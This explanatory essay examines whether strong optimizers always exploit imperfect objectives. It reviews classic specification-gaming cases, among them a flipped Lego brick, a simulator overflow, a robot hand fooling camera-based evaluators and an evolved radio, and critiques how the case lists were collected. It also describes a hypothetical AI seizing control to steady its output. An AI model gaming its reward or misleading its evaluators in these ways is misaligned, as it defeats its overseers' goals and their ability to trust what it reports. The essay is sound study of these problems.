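# Do strong optimizers always find loopholes? The argument from the classical gaming cases

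## What are the classical gaming cases?

Specification gaming occurs when a search or learning algorithm scores well on the objective its designers wrote but misses the result they wanted. Researchers have recorded examples since the 1980s in artificial evolution, robotics and game-playing programs. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) counted around 60 of them in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind. Many writers have concluded from such cases that any strong optimizer, whatever its design, will find the loopholes in an imperfect objective. How far the cases support that conclusion depends partly on what happened in them, and the retellings are sometimes neater than the originals.

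### Objectives and the procedures that maximize them

An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches among candidates for one with a high score. The candidates may be circuit designs, computer programs or ways of moving a robot arm. The rule that assigns the score is the *objective*. The *intended goal* is what the designer wanted, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the difference with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a reasonable time and nothing broken on the way. The software gets a formula, perhaps one that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This formula is a *proxy* for the goal. A *loophole* is a gap in the proxy, and an *exploit* is a way of using that gap to score well.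 Proxies are often good enough, and Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks where a good-enough proxy is easy to find, such as sorting images into categories.

Two kinds of optimizer produced the cases below. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that one of them, evolutionary search, works much like animal breeding. The computer keeps a population of candidates and scores each one with a *fitness function*, which for a legged robot might measure how far it walks before it falls. High scorers are more likely to be copied, with small random changes, and the cycle repeats for many generations. The researcher's purpose affects this process only through the fitness function and the test conditions.

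In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Early in training the agent acts more or less at random, and it can learn only from rewards it happens to come across.

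### The Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. When they tried the obvious reward, one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise, the agent learned nothing, because random movements of an arm and three fingers almost never stack a brick. They therefore also rewarded intermediate stages, a practice called *reward shaping*. In the published version, the agent gets 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for the finished stack.

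Popov and colleagues used height to detect a grasp. A brick counted as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. At some stage of the design, however, the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The trained arm collected the reward by flipping the brick upside down, which put the bottom face a brick's height above the table without anything holding it.

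Popov and colleagues mention the flip in half a sentence, as one of several failures they ran into while designing the reward. They also show it in a video, where the fault is obvious from the arm's movement. In another failure, the agent left the bricks unstacked because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

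Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, present the height of the bottom face as the reward for the whole stacking task. That makes the designers' mistake look larger than it was in the original account, where the wrong reference point spoiled one component of a longer reward. The objective fails to match the goal in both versions, but the versions differ in how crude the objective was and how much work it took to fix.

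### The aircraft brake

A sensible measure can also go wrong because the instrument behind it is faulty. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher in Sweden, used evolutionary search to write control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes how the incoming aircraft hooks a cable that runs to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the braking pressure on the drums anew for every 10 metres of cable. The programs were meant to smoothly stop aircraft weighing 4 to 25 tonnes and travelling at 30 to 100 metres per second, without damaging the equipment or the airframe or injuring the pilot.

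The written objective was a sum of penalties. A simulator worked out each landing, and a program lost marks for failures on four counts:

- the aircraft ran past 335 metres;
- the force on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons;
- the deceleration exceeded 2.8 g;
- the pull on the hook exceeded the structural limit of the aircraft.

A perfect program would score zero. As a statement of what a brake should do, the list is hard to fault.

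Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Feldt, report that he expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Computers store a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a value too large for that space can roll over to zero, much as an old car's mileage counter does. The evolved programs braked with such enormous force that the simulator's calculation of the force at the hook overflowed and sometimes came out as zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot and applied no penalty, although the same program would have been disastrous on a real landing strip.

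The scores themselves gave the exploit away, because they were too good for so hard a problem. A search for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm turned up nothing, and suspicion then fell on the simulator. The results that Feldt published in 1998 show what honest difficulty looked like in this task: of 80 evolved programs, the best failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings. In the same paper he calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure", since one environment judges every program and an error there affects them all. (Lehman and colleagues place the brake on an aircraft carrier and Feldt on a runway, which makes no difference to the mechanism.)

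### The robot hand

The reward for the Lego arm and the penalties for the brake were formulas that people wrote by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a number to each moment of behaviour. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of those numbers over two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers clip A is

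e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward, while new clips keep going to the human and new choices keep correcting the model. With about 900 comparisons, and less than an hour of human time, the method taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a movement that is easy to recognize and awkward to define.

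OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced this work, also describes a failure. A robot hand was meant to grasp an object, but it was trained to maximize a reward model's estimate of what human evaluators would approve of. The evaluators saw the scene through a camera, and the hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI does not say how the team discovered this. The team addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

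Training made behaviour more likely when the model predicted approval for it, and a hand in the right line of sight won approval just as a real grasp would have. This explains such policies without a plan to deceive, though OpenAI's description of them as ones that "trick the evaluators" suggests one.

A learned reward can also go wrong when the human judges are right. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Their answer was to collect new comparisons throughout training. This would not have helped with the hand while the evaluators could not see depth.

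### The evolved radio

Unlike the arm, the brake and the hand, which existed only in simulation, Paul Layzell's circuits were physical. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board of programmable switches that can wire a set of components together in any pattern. Evolutionary search proposed a pattern, the board wired it in under a millisecond, and instruments measured the output. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. He wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz) using ten transistors and no capacitors. Conventional designs rely on a capacitor for their timing, and large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip.

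In early attempts he rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, and evolution got nowhere, since a random tangle of transistors practically never oscillates. He then decided to reward any strong output, noise included, to get the process started. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second the fitness function was

amplitude + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − frequency|),

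where k is a constant and the ratio in the middle rewards a steady frequency. Below that threshold only amplitude counted. He set the threshold there so that the 50-cycle hum of the British mains supply would not pass for oscillation, which means that he had already thought about stray signals and shut one of them out.

Ten of the 20 runs produced the intended oscillator, with a frequency within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency unstable. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks and an open switch served as the aerial, although the switch was not one of the components intended for use in the circuits. Other circuits also depended on things outside the design.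 One worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was leaking to earth through the instrument. Some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the parts of the world that the experimenter thought relevant. On a real board, the search can use anything within reach that affects the voltage. The loophole depended on the fitness function as well as the unplanned hardware. Without the function's deliberate concession to noise, an amplifier for stray signals would have had less to gain. The case therefore belongs partly with the Lego brick, as a measure that rewarded the wrong thing, and sorting such cases by cause will always be rough.

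### What the term covers

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. The brake case therefore qualifies even though Feldt's penalties were sound, because the fault was in the simulation that supplied their inputs.

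Reinforcement-learning researchers usually call these failures *reward hacking*, as *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* does. The Lego arm and the robot hand are examples of reward hacking. The brake and the radio came from evolutionary search, which uses a fitness function instead of a reward, so the wider term fits them better.

Lehman and colleagues connect the evolutionary cases to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law comes from observing human institutions, and its familiar examples don't require computers. Rudner and Toner give the example of a firm that wants its staff to understand a subject and requires yearly training, which employees attend but ignore. Specification gaming is one way a measure can fail when it is optimized, and it involves a particular behaviour that an observer can identify as exploiting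 the gap between the measure and the goal. A measure may also lose its value gradually, without any single exploit to identify.

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so poor performance alone does not qualify. Feldt's 80 programs failed about 13% of their test landings on average, often because they braked light, fast aircraft too hard. Those failures were not gaming because the bad braking received a low score, whereas in the overflow case terrible braking received a nearly perfect one.

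It is harder to distinguish a hack from a solution that is merely surprising. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. Both were unexpected ways to get a high score, and the researchers concede that they have no objective method for telling hacks and surprising solutions apart. Almost anyone would call the flipped brick a hack, as they would the racing boat that circled a course collecting bonus points and never finished. The radio is harder to classify. It failed as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell published it as a different kind of success because, to their knowledge, it was only the second device ever to have built its own sensor in the way that natural evolution does.

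## How does the argument get from these cases to all strong optimizers?

Different people built the systems in the brick, brake, hand and radio cases, using different methods, and the faults lay in a reference point, a simulator, a camera angle and an allowance for noise, respectively. Some writers take this variety as evidence that finding loopholes is a property of strong optimization itself, a claim that can be called the *general thesis*.

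Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make this inference explicitly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They write that reward hacking has turned up in "so many different domains" that it "may be a deep and general problem", and they expect it to become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex. Just as a more complicated program is more likely to contain a bug, they argue, an agent with more available strategies is more likely to have one that works as a hack.

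They also argue that bad objectives have common causes, in response to the objection that each one is a single designer's mistake and the remedy is to make fewer mistakes. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, because the reward depends on what the robot sees, not on whether the office is clean. Consumption of cleaning supplies normally tracks the work done, but a robot that earns reward for using them up can pour bleach down the drain. A more careful designer would avoid both rewards but would still have to work with imperfect sensors and with correlations that hold only under ordinary conditions.

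Krakovna and colleagues argue that if the objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. They also reply to the objection that simulator bugs have no counterpart in the real world. One simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It could do this because its designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulated physics. The designer of a traffic-routing system could just as easily assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

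Lehman and colleagues use the most sweeping wording, suggesting that evolutionary surprises "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems". This is a claim about surprise, which includes more than gaming. Only two of their four categories of anecdote, misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, are mainly about gaming. The other two contain legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and solutions that resemble those of living things. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for leaving it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Its solution was surprising, but it is not evidence that optimizers game their objectives.

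In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) apply the thesis to language models trained with a descendant of the method behind the robot hand. They call reward hacking a "fundamental" problem, meaning that developers cannot fully solve it without switching to a different method. They argue that a learned reward model will always contain some error, and that it predicts what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. As an example, they say that language models often learn to produce nonsensical text when their training includes no penalty for drifting from the original model.

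### The argument in steps

None of these works lays out the whole inference, but their claims fit together roughly as follows:

1. Optimizers have exploited their objectives under many algorithms, in many domains and for many designers.
2. So no single algorithm, domain or designer explains the exploits.
3. What the cases share is the optimization of an imperfect objective.
4. So optimizing an imperfect objective is what produces exploits.
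5. Future systems will optimize harder, and their objectives will still be imperfect.
6. So future systems will exploit their objectives too.

The opening premise is well supported across domains. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. Physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at the same point in space. A search for underground rock layouts that would match the echoes of controlled explosions produced high-scoring layouts that an expert dismissed as absurd. The cases cover a narrower range of algorithms. All three of these examples come from evolutionary search, and most of the other classical cases come from either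 evolutionary search or reinforcement learning. The premise also needs the cases to be independent of one another, since repeated instances of the same mistake would count as only one case.

Even if no single algorithm, domain or designer explains all the cases, they could still have unrelated causes, just as house fires can start from faulty wiring, lightning or arson. The argument therefore depends on the reply by Amodei and colleagues about common causes. Without it, a doubter can accept every case and still see only separate errors.

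The premise about the future contains two predictions, and the second is less secure. Krakovna and colleagues say that researchers' ability to specify tasks must keep up with agents' ability to find novel solutions. That advice would be pointless if keeping up were impossible. Amodei and colleagues propose ten countermeasures, including capping the reward, combining several rewards and deliberately planting vulnerabilities as trip wires. They think a full solution would be very difficult, but they don't claim that strong optimizers always find loopholes.

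### Three versions of the conclusion

The conclusion that future systems "will" exploit their objectives can mean at least three things, and they need very different support.

| Version | Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Strong optimizers can game some imperfect objectives. | One well-documented case |
| Frequency | Strong optimizers usually game imperfect objectives. | A count of all attempts, gamed or not |
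| Universal | Any sufficiently strong optimizer always games an imperfect objective. | A proof, or a mechanism that allows no exceptions |

Hardly anyone disputes the existence version. People do dispute the frequency and universal versions, and proponents move between these two, sometimes within a page. Casper and colleagues make the universal claim in a heading, where they write that optimizing an imperfect proxy "leads to reward hacking". In the text below it, they make only the frequency claim, that strong optimization of such a proxy "tends to" cause poor performance on the real goal.

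The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also made both weaker and stronger versions of the claim. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often" set the others to extreme values. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he goes much further and writes that a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences perfectly are "all that is needed to assure catastrophe". This is close to the universal version, and in one respect stronger, because an exploit can be harmless, as the flipped brick was. However, Russell is criticizing machines that pursue a fixed, known objective, not optimization in general. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective.

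The word "universal" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every strong optimizer games at least one objective that somebody could write for it, or that every strong optimizer games every imperfect objective. The first claim is weaker and could be true even if gaming were rare for the objectives people actually use. An engineer would need the second claim to conclude, from the mere fact that an objective is imperfect, that a strong enough system will exploit it.

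### What a shared factor can show

Inferring a cause from a shared factor is what the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843 as the *method of agreement*. If the instances of an effect have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is probably the cause or part of it. When ten guests fall ill after a wedding and the fish is the only dish that all ten ate, we suspect the fish. But if forty other guests ate the fish and stayed well, it cannot be sufficient for the illness, and an investigator who questions only the ten patients will not learn about those forty.

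The method requires the cases to differ in everything else that matters, but the gaming cases share other relevant features. In most of them, the objective was an early draft, and the optimizer had no information about the intended goal except the score. The use of early drafts is a serious rival explanation, because revision often helped. Popov and colleagues' Lego arm stacked its bricks reliably once they corrected the reward. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg also produced properly repaired programs after researchers changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours. The corrected objectives were still proxies, so perhaps gaming is typical of untested objectives and much less typical of imperfect ones in general. A proponent can answer, with Krakovna and colleagues, that the revisions closed only the loopholes those particular optimizers could find.

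The shared factor is also suspiciously easy to find. Every case of specification gaming involves an optimizer and an imperfect objective by definition, whatever its real cause. In the wedding example, an investigator who questioned only guests who ordered the fish would naturally find that all the patients had eaten it.

To show that the factor is sufficient, one would have to look for cases where it was present but gaming did not follow. The radio experiment includes some: half of Layzell's 20 runs produced the intended oscillator under the same imperfect objective that led other runs to produce a radio. So optimizing an imperfect objective does not guarantee gaming, at least at that level of optimization.

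A defender of the universal version can reasonably rely on the qualification about level, since a more powerful search might have produced radios in all 20 runs. But the argument then depends on what happens as optimization gets stronger, and a list of exploits by different optimizers on different tasks cannot show that. Showing it would require a comparison on one task, with the objective held fixed while the strength of the optimizer varies. Mill also had methods for this, which compare cases that differ in a single respect or track whether the effect grows with the suspected cause.

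One of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes comes close to such a comparison. Researchers had used a non-evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses and identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. Evolutionary search then found a design that scored twice as well and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The search that scored better produced the more absurd design, as Krakovna and colleagues would predict. But this is only one comparison, and the two algorithms differed in kind as well as in strength.

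### Induction and explanation

A proponent might object that the discussion so far treats the argument as a clumsy version of a better one. Two kinds of reasoning can lead from cases to a generalization, and they require different things of the cases.

Plain induction projects an observed proportion onto new cases. If 90 of 100 projects with imperfect objectives had ended in gaming, it would be reasonable to expect something similar of the next hundred. This inference requires a sample that includes projects where nothing went wrong. A list of exploits leaves those projects out, so the rate of gaming can't be estimated from it. Even a proper sample of past projects would not be enough to establish the general thesis, which concerns systems stronger than any in the sample.

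*Inference to the best explanation* accepts a hypothesis because it accounts for the facts better than its rivals do, so it doesn't need a proportion. This is the more charitable reading of Amodei and colleagues, and on this reading the variety of the cases matters because it helps rule out rival explanations. A quirk of evolutionary search would not explain why exploits also appear in reinforcement learning. Hand-written formulas would not explain the robot hand, where the exploit appeared even though the model learned the reward from human judgements. A better explanation is that all these procedures favour whatever scores higher, and nothing in them distinguishes a score earned in the intended way from one earned in another.

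That explanation of why an exploit survives once a search has found it is hard to improve on. How often this happens depends on how many objectives contain an exploit that outscores the intended solution, and on how likely the search is to reach the exploit before it settles on something else. Gaming will be the normal result of strong optimization if both numbers are high and an occasional nuisance if they are low, although the mechanism is the same. The explanation therefore fully supports the existence version and gives a reason to take the frequency version seriously, but it doesn't establish the two numbers that the frequency version depends on.

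Nor does the explanation that Amodei and colleagues themselves offer make strength the only driver. They list six sources of reward hacking:

- goals that the agent can observe only in part;
- the complexity of the whole system;
- rewards that refer to abstract concepts;
- Goodhart's law;
- feedback loops, such as an advertising program that prints popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular still;
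- the fact that a physical device computes the reward, so that an agent could tamper with it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several sources of reward hacking, but it describes only Goodhart's law in terms of how strongly a system optimizes. The others depend more on the setting. The paper concedes that in relatively simple systems these problems may not occur, or that developers can correct them without much harm. So its evidence links reward hacking to complicated environments at least as much as to powerful optimizers, and environments don't necessarily become more complicated as optimizers become more powerful.

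### Arguing from maximization itself

Russell's remark about neglected variables supports the conclusion in another way, without relying on collected cases. Suppose a workshop has ten hours to divide between production and safety checks, and a planning program is scored only on production. The best plan by that score is ten hours of production and no checks, because checks take time from production and add nothing to the score. If checks took no time from production, cutting them would not raise the score. The argument therefore needs a trade-off between what the objective counts and what it leaves out, so Russell is right to say "often" rather than "always".

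The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* calls the claim "not immediately obvious". Its example is an AI that runs a widget business. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods yield 15, dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields 10^60. An AI that maximizes widgets without limit will prefer to take over the world, but one with a target of 15 could apparently use the efficient methods and leave everything else alone.

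This reassurance fails once chance enters. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the score be −(v − 15)², which is highest when v is exactly 15. If output varies at random, the expected score is

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

where E(v) is the average output and Var(v), the variance, measures how widely output scatters around that average. A factory that makes 14 widgets half the time and 16 the other half has the right average, so the second term is zero, but the variance is 1 and the expected score is −1. The AI can still gain by making output steadier. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or, at the extreme, remove people who could interfere. A modest target thus turns into an extreme demand on a quantity that its designer never thought about.

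The algebra shows that a system has an incentive, but the system will act on it only if it has the means and can discover them. *AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a related doubt, arguing that a system will probably push neglected variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. The evolved radio is evidence against this as a general rule, since Layzell's search had no model of its surroundings. The doubt is more convincing when a system must plan a drastic step that it cannot practise.

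The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers that situation in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. Bostrom grants that such an intelligent machine would know what its programmers meant, but says its goal would still be to produce smiles. On this view, more intelligence would not help unless the programmers had managed to make their intentions part of the goal.

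According to an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, even a minor error in the goal gives a superintelligent AI "the capacity to fail" disastrously. This claim is about what could happen, so it belongs with the existence version. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim because he is discussing failures that allow no second attempt, where even a modest probability would be alarming. Popov and Layzell, by contrast, could look at what had gone wrong, change the setup and run the search again.

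## How were the cases collected, and how often does gaming occur when every trial is counted?

The classical cases are best known from two collections, the paper by Lehman and colleagues and a public list that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind has kept since 2018. Their compilers looked for good examples and found many. But testing the frequency version of the thesis requires a count of all attempts, including those in which the optimizer did what its designers wanted.

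### A call for anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, the study of evolutionary processes inside computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors whose submissions were chosen became co-authors of the paper, so people had a reason to send their best story. The accounts are first-hand and the organizers checked them, so they are more trustworthy than the versions that had circulated at conferences, but not necessarily more typical.

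The organizers wanted to persuade biologists that digital evolution is creative, and only 11 of the 27 headings in their collection belong to the two gaming categories. One of the other anecdotes shows how easily a surprising solution can be mistaken for an exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing a system on a problem where a program must learn to forward the right input signal, and the evolved solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input. It was correct every time, because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules as well as on the rules themselves.

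Lehman and colleagues conclude from the "diversity and abundance" of their examples that surprise in digital evolution is common. But abundance alone can't show this, because ninety submissions would be a lot from a hundred experiments and very few from a hundred thousand, and the paper doesn't report how many experiments the contributors had run. The organizers' testimony is better evidence. They write that a gap between what they meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way evolution surprises them. Their years in the field earn this claim some trust, but it only compares gaming with other surprises and doesn't show how often gaming occurs across all experiments. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, and admit that the survey would depend on self-reports.

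### A spreadsheet with a submission form

Krakovna started from lists that other people had compiled and added a form where anyone could submit a case. Her list had 30 entries when she posted it in April 2018 and, according to Krakovna and colleagues, had grown to around 60 two years later. Some of that growth came from publicity. In the discussion under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she mentions that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

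An archived copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, records where each case came from. Many entries cite research papers, and about a dozen of those came from Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the two lists overlap. Other entries come from YouTube videos, a game developer's blog or an anonymous submission. One comes from a tweet by someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for moving fast without hitting the bumper sensors. The network learned to drive the Roomba backwards because it has no bumpers on the back.

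Krakovna screened the submissions and kept those that fit her definition of specification gaming. The list therefore leaves out systems that learned the intended behavior, such as a vacuum cleaner that learned to avoid the furniture. This is reasonable for a list of examples, but treating the list as a sample of all trials would give a gaming rate of 100%.

The short descriptions can also omit runs without gaming, even when the original source reported them. The entry for the evolved radio, for example, does not mention that half of Layzell's runs produced the intended oscillator.

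### Why the length of a list gives no rate

Suppose that researchers have carried out N projects with imperfect objectives. An optimizer gamed the objective in a share g of them, and a share r of the gamed projects reached a list. The length of the list is then

N × g × r.

A list of 60 cases could come from 10,000 projects with a gaming rate of 0.6% if people reported every case, or from 10,000 projects with a gaming rate of 60% if they reported one case in a hundred. Readers see only the length of the list, which is the product of the number of projects, the gaming rate g and the reporting rate. They don't know any of these three factors, so they can't use the list alone to test the frequency version of the thesis, which is a claim about g.

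Selection biases the lists in both directions, so it is unclear whether they make gaming look more or less common than it is. Striking cases spread easily, since a robot arm that flips a brick over makes a better video than one that stacks it, and the lists leave out successes. A reader who knows the field mainly through such cases will probably overestimate how common gaming is.

On the other hand, researchers have good reasons to leave exploits out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues explain that authors conventionally report the final successful experiments as though they were the only ones, and that reviewers often punish departures from this convention. Researchers treat an exploit found along the way as an obstacle, so they fix it and continue. Before the video game NERO came out in 2005, its evolving robots learned to use a little-known bug in the game engine to wiggle up walls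 they were supposed to walk around. The developers fixed the bug, and players of the finished game would not have known about it. Even an exploit that is published may get little space, as when Popov and colleagues gave the flipped brick half a sentence.

Some exploits may also go unnoticed. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated the two, and the best networks reversed their last answer without using any information about the object. The researchers became suspicious because these networks had almost no connections and didn't use most of their input. A network that used the same trick but kept its connections might have been mistaken for a success.

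The underreporting argument is a fair reply to the objection that 60 cases in several decades is a small number. But it does not show that the rate of gaming is high, because successes also go unpublished.

### The jumping creatures

Peter Krcah's experiments show how much the missing numbers matter. Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. In the first set of experiments, a creature's fitness was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This objective is imperfect because a tall creature has a high centre of gravity without jumping. Lehman and colleagues report that the experiments still produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. The search only "occasionally" produced a tall, motionless tower instead.

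Krcah then changed the objective to remove the advantage of height. Fitness became the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the creatures that evolved under this rule were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

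Both proponents and doubters can cite this case. The correction replaced one loophole with another worth far more points, as Krakovna and colleagues' warning about intricate exploits would suggest. But the first objective had an obvious loophole, and evolution usually seems to have ended somewhere else. "Usually" is an inference from "occasionally", and Lehman and colleagues don't report the number of runs. A tower in one of every five runs or one of every fifty would fit the word, but the two rates would suggest quite different levels of danger from an obvious loophole.

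The spreadsheet's entry describes creatures that "developed a long vertical pole and flipped over instead of jumping". It omits that only some of them did so and that an earlier flawed objective had mostly produced real jumpers.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reported the outcome for every flawed objective they built, including those that caused no trouble. They used four simulated environments:

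- road traffic, in which the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers;
- an epidemic modelled on COVID in Austin, Texas, in which it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules;
- Riverraid, an Atari game in which it flies a plane over a river;
- diabetes care, in which it gives a patient insulin.

Each environment had a true reward and one or more proxies, with nine proxies in all. The proxies were wrong in three ways. *Misweighting* means the proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. *Ontological* misspecification means it uses a different quantity from the intended one, such as average speed instead of commuting time. An error of *scope* means it measures too small an area or period.

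They trained agents on the proxy alone and then scored them on the true reward. For each proxy, they compared neural networks of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. They recorded misalignment if the true reward dropped. The collected cases lack a controlled comparison like this one.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward drop? |
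|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes |
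| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes |

The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the drop was sudden once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true reward increased with shorter commutes, and the proxy increased with higher average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped cars could not complete their commutes.

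The kind of flaw seems to have mattered. Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a drop, compared with three of the four that used the wrong quantity. With so few cases this could be chance, but it fits the paper's finding that proxies highly correlated with the true reward did not produce reward hacking, while negatively correlated ones produced the most. Proxies with a moderate positive correlation could still produce it.

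The four proxies without a drop in true reward are harder to interpret than the table suggests. In the Riverraid task with a shooting penalty, the agent earned reward for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks fired less, but they survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so optimizing the flawed proxy also raised the true reward. Yet some of the agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while time went on, which let them survive without shooting. Krakovna and colleagues would surely call that specification gaming, although the table has a "no" for this proxy because the true reward did not fall as networks grew. Another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, also showed no drop as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent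 on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Some of the five positive results, on the other hand, may not be clear cases of gaming. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which is what the proxy rewarded. But they used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because they based the true reward on the cost to a patient with little money. This is a real conflict of interests, but few people would call good blood-sugar control a hack. The COVID agent whose proxy left out politics imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The problem was that the public might not have tolerated restrictions before seeing a reason for them.

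So the figure of five out of nine counts drops in the true reward, and the number of hacks in the narrower sense could be higher or lower. Even if the nine proxies were a random sample of imperfect objectives, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 86%. But Pan and colleagues built them to study reward hacking. An engineer who wants a good result would try to avoid flaws in the proxy, though perhaps without success.

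To test methods for detecting bad behaviour, the researchers also collected policies of various sizes trained on five of the traffic and COVID proxies. One researcher labelled each policy by its true reward relative to the others. After ambiguous cases were excluded, 38 of 74 policies were "problematic". About half of the policies trained on these flawed proxies were therefore acceptable by this relative standard, mostly because smaller networks did not find the exploit.

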